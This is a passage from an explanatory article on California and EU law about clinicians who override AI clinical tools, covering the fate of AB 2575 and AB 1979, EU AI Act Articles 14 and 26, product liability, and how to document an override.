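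Hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the California Medical Association also opposed it, although the bill would have protected doctors too. Opponents wrote in the California Hospital Association's letter of August 18, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. They also feared that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's error through discipline or peer review.

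The hospitals' worry also came up in April, when the state board that licenses therapists and social workers discussed an early version of the bill. Its committee heard that the ban on retaliation might go too far by shielding employees from professional accountability (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Legislators then narrowed the ban to punishment "based solely on" a worker's override of a tool or reliance on it, and added that workers still had to meet the standard of care.

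The final text would also have required workers to follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept a tool's output. The association's later summary, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, still describes the bill as prohibiting adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is misleading, because a hospital could have disciplined a nurse who rejected a correct sepsis alert without examining the patient. Failing to examine the patient is poor care whether or not a tool is involved.

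The objection is stronger against the Senate bill, which protects any override that the clinician judged appropriate. California's approach seems better because it would have protected a clinician whose reasonable decision turned out badly, but not one whose care was incompetent. If the override was itself the poor care, the hospital and the clinician would still have disagreed about whether the hospital was punishing the override or the poor care.

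### Passage, veto and the law that California kept

The Assembly passed AB 2575 by 48 votes to 15 in May. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* shows that the Senate voted 18 to 10 in favor on August 28, three votes short of the 21 needed to pass it. Senators agreed to reconsider the bill and amended it the same day. On August 31 the Senate passed it, and the Assembly accepted the changes by 51 votes to 16.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to the ban on retaliation because it would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. His veto message did not discuss the liability clause, so his view of it is unknown.

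The final text was meant to avoid this problem by leaving courts and licensing boards to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, rather than requiring the Commissioner to do so. But the Commissioner still had to determine why the employer had acted. If a hospital said it had dismissed a nurse for dangerous care, the Commissioner would have struggled to test that claim without some view of whether the care was dangerous. Newsom's objection therefore remains reasonable, though a panel of clinicians advising the Commissioner might have resolved it.

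On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Member Mia Bonta's AB 1979, which requires health facilities, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when a tool informs their care. They may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, according to CalMatters. Violations by physicians go to the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop a prohibited use. AB 1979 also brings health care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law. The hospital association took a neutral position on the amended bill, according to its page *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*.

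The two decisions were part of a wider bargain. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had pressed Newsom, who is expected to run for president, to sign nine AI bills, and that he signed seven.

AB 1979 protects clinicians less than AB 2575 would have. A hospital that dismissed a doctor for a justified override might be failing to preserve independent judgement, but the law has no dedicated complaint process through which the doctor could get the job back. California already forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who report concerns about the quality of care, so a nurse who overrides a tool and reports its error to the hospital has a stronger legal position than one who only overrides it.

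### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law starts with the design of the tool. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
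- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

Most AI that recommends a diagnosis or treatment will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. A tool that only follows rules written by people is generally not AI under the Act, so a simple if-then antibiotic guideline may fall outside Article 14.

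Article 26 requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A junior doctor who has completed a course but needs a manager's permission for every override lacks the required authority. A hard stop that a pharmacist can release quickly is easier to reconcile with the Act, since a person still makes the final decision.

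These rules do not apply to medical tools yet. Amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the start date for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Article 4, which took effect on February 2, 2025, required developers and users of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, to ensure as far as they could that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage such training. The proposal left Article 26 in place, so a hospital with a high-risk tool should plan to meet that stricter rule.

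The Act does not stop a hospital from disciplining a clinician over an override, and it does not settle who pays an injured patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly answers the second question. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective tool injures a patient, the manufacturer's liability to that patient is not reduced because a doctor also made a mistake. This goes further than AB 2575, which would have let developers argue that the doctor was partly at fault.

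### What to record when overriding

A clinician who overrides should write the reason down at the time, because a jury may otherwise see only the tool's advice and the bad outcome. For an override with serious consequences, the note should cover:

1. what the tool recommended and what the clinician did instead
2. the fact or judgement behind the difference, and where it came from
3. why the chosen treatment is acceptable, preferably with the guideline that supports it
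4. what the patient wanted, and whom the clinician consulted
5. what to watch for, and when to review the decision.

For the woman with pneumonia, the note could read:

> Tool advised amoxicillin; no allergy on record. Daughter reports throat swelling and a night in intensive care after penicillin abroad. Gave doxycycline, an alternative in the local guideline. Patient agrees. Allergy added to record. Review tomorrow morning, sooner if breathing worsens.

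This takes a minute or two to write and gives a jury far more to go on than "clinical judgement" would.

An honest note can also count against its author. If a doctor writes that the patient "looked ill" and gives an extended-spectrum drug that causes a severe bowel infection, the note is evidence that the reason was weak. That risk is a good reason to reconsider the order before placing it. Nobody should rewrite a note after the patient has been harmed, since the software usually records the time of every change and a jury will probably assume the change was meant to hide something. A clinician who learns something later should add a new, dated entry.

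A clinician who accepts the advice may also need to write a note. A doctor who asks about allergies, hears that there are none and prescribes amoxicillin should record the question and the answer, because the log won't include them.

The hospital has to keep the rest of the evidence. It should preserve its audit log, because an updated tool may give different advice for the same patient a year later. It should also keep the error rates it measured for the version in use at the time, because a doctor sued three years later cannot reconstruct them. In the brain bleed experiment, such figures removed the entire disadvantage of having disagreed with the AI.
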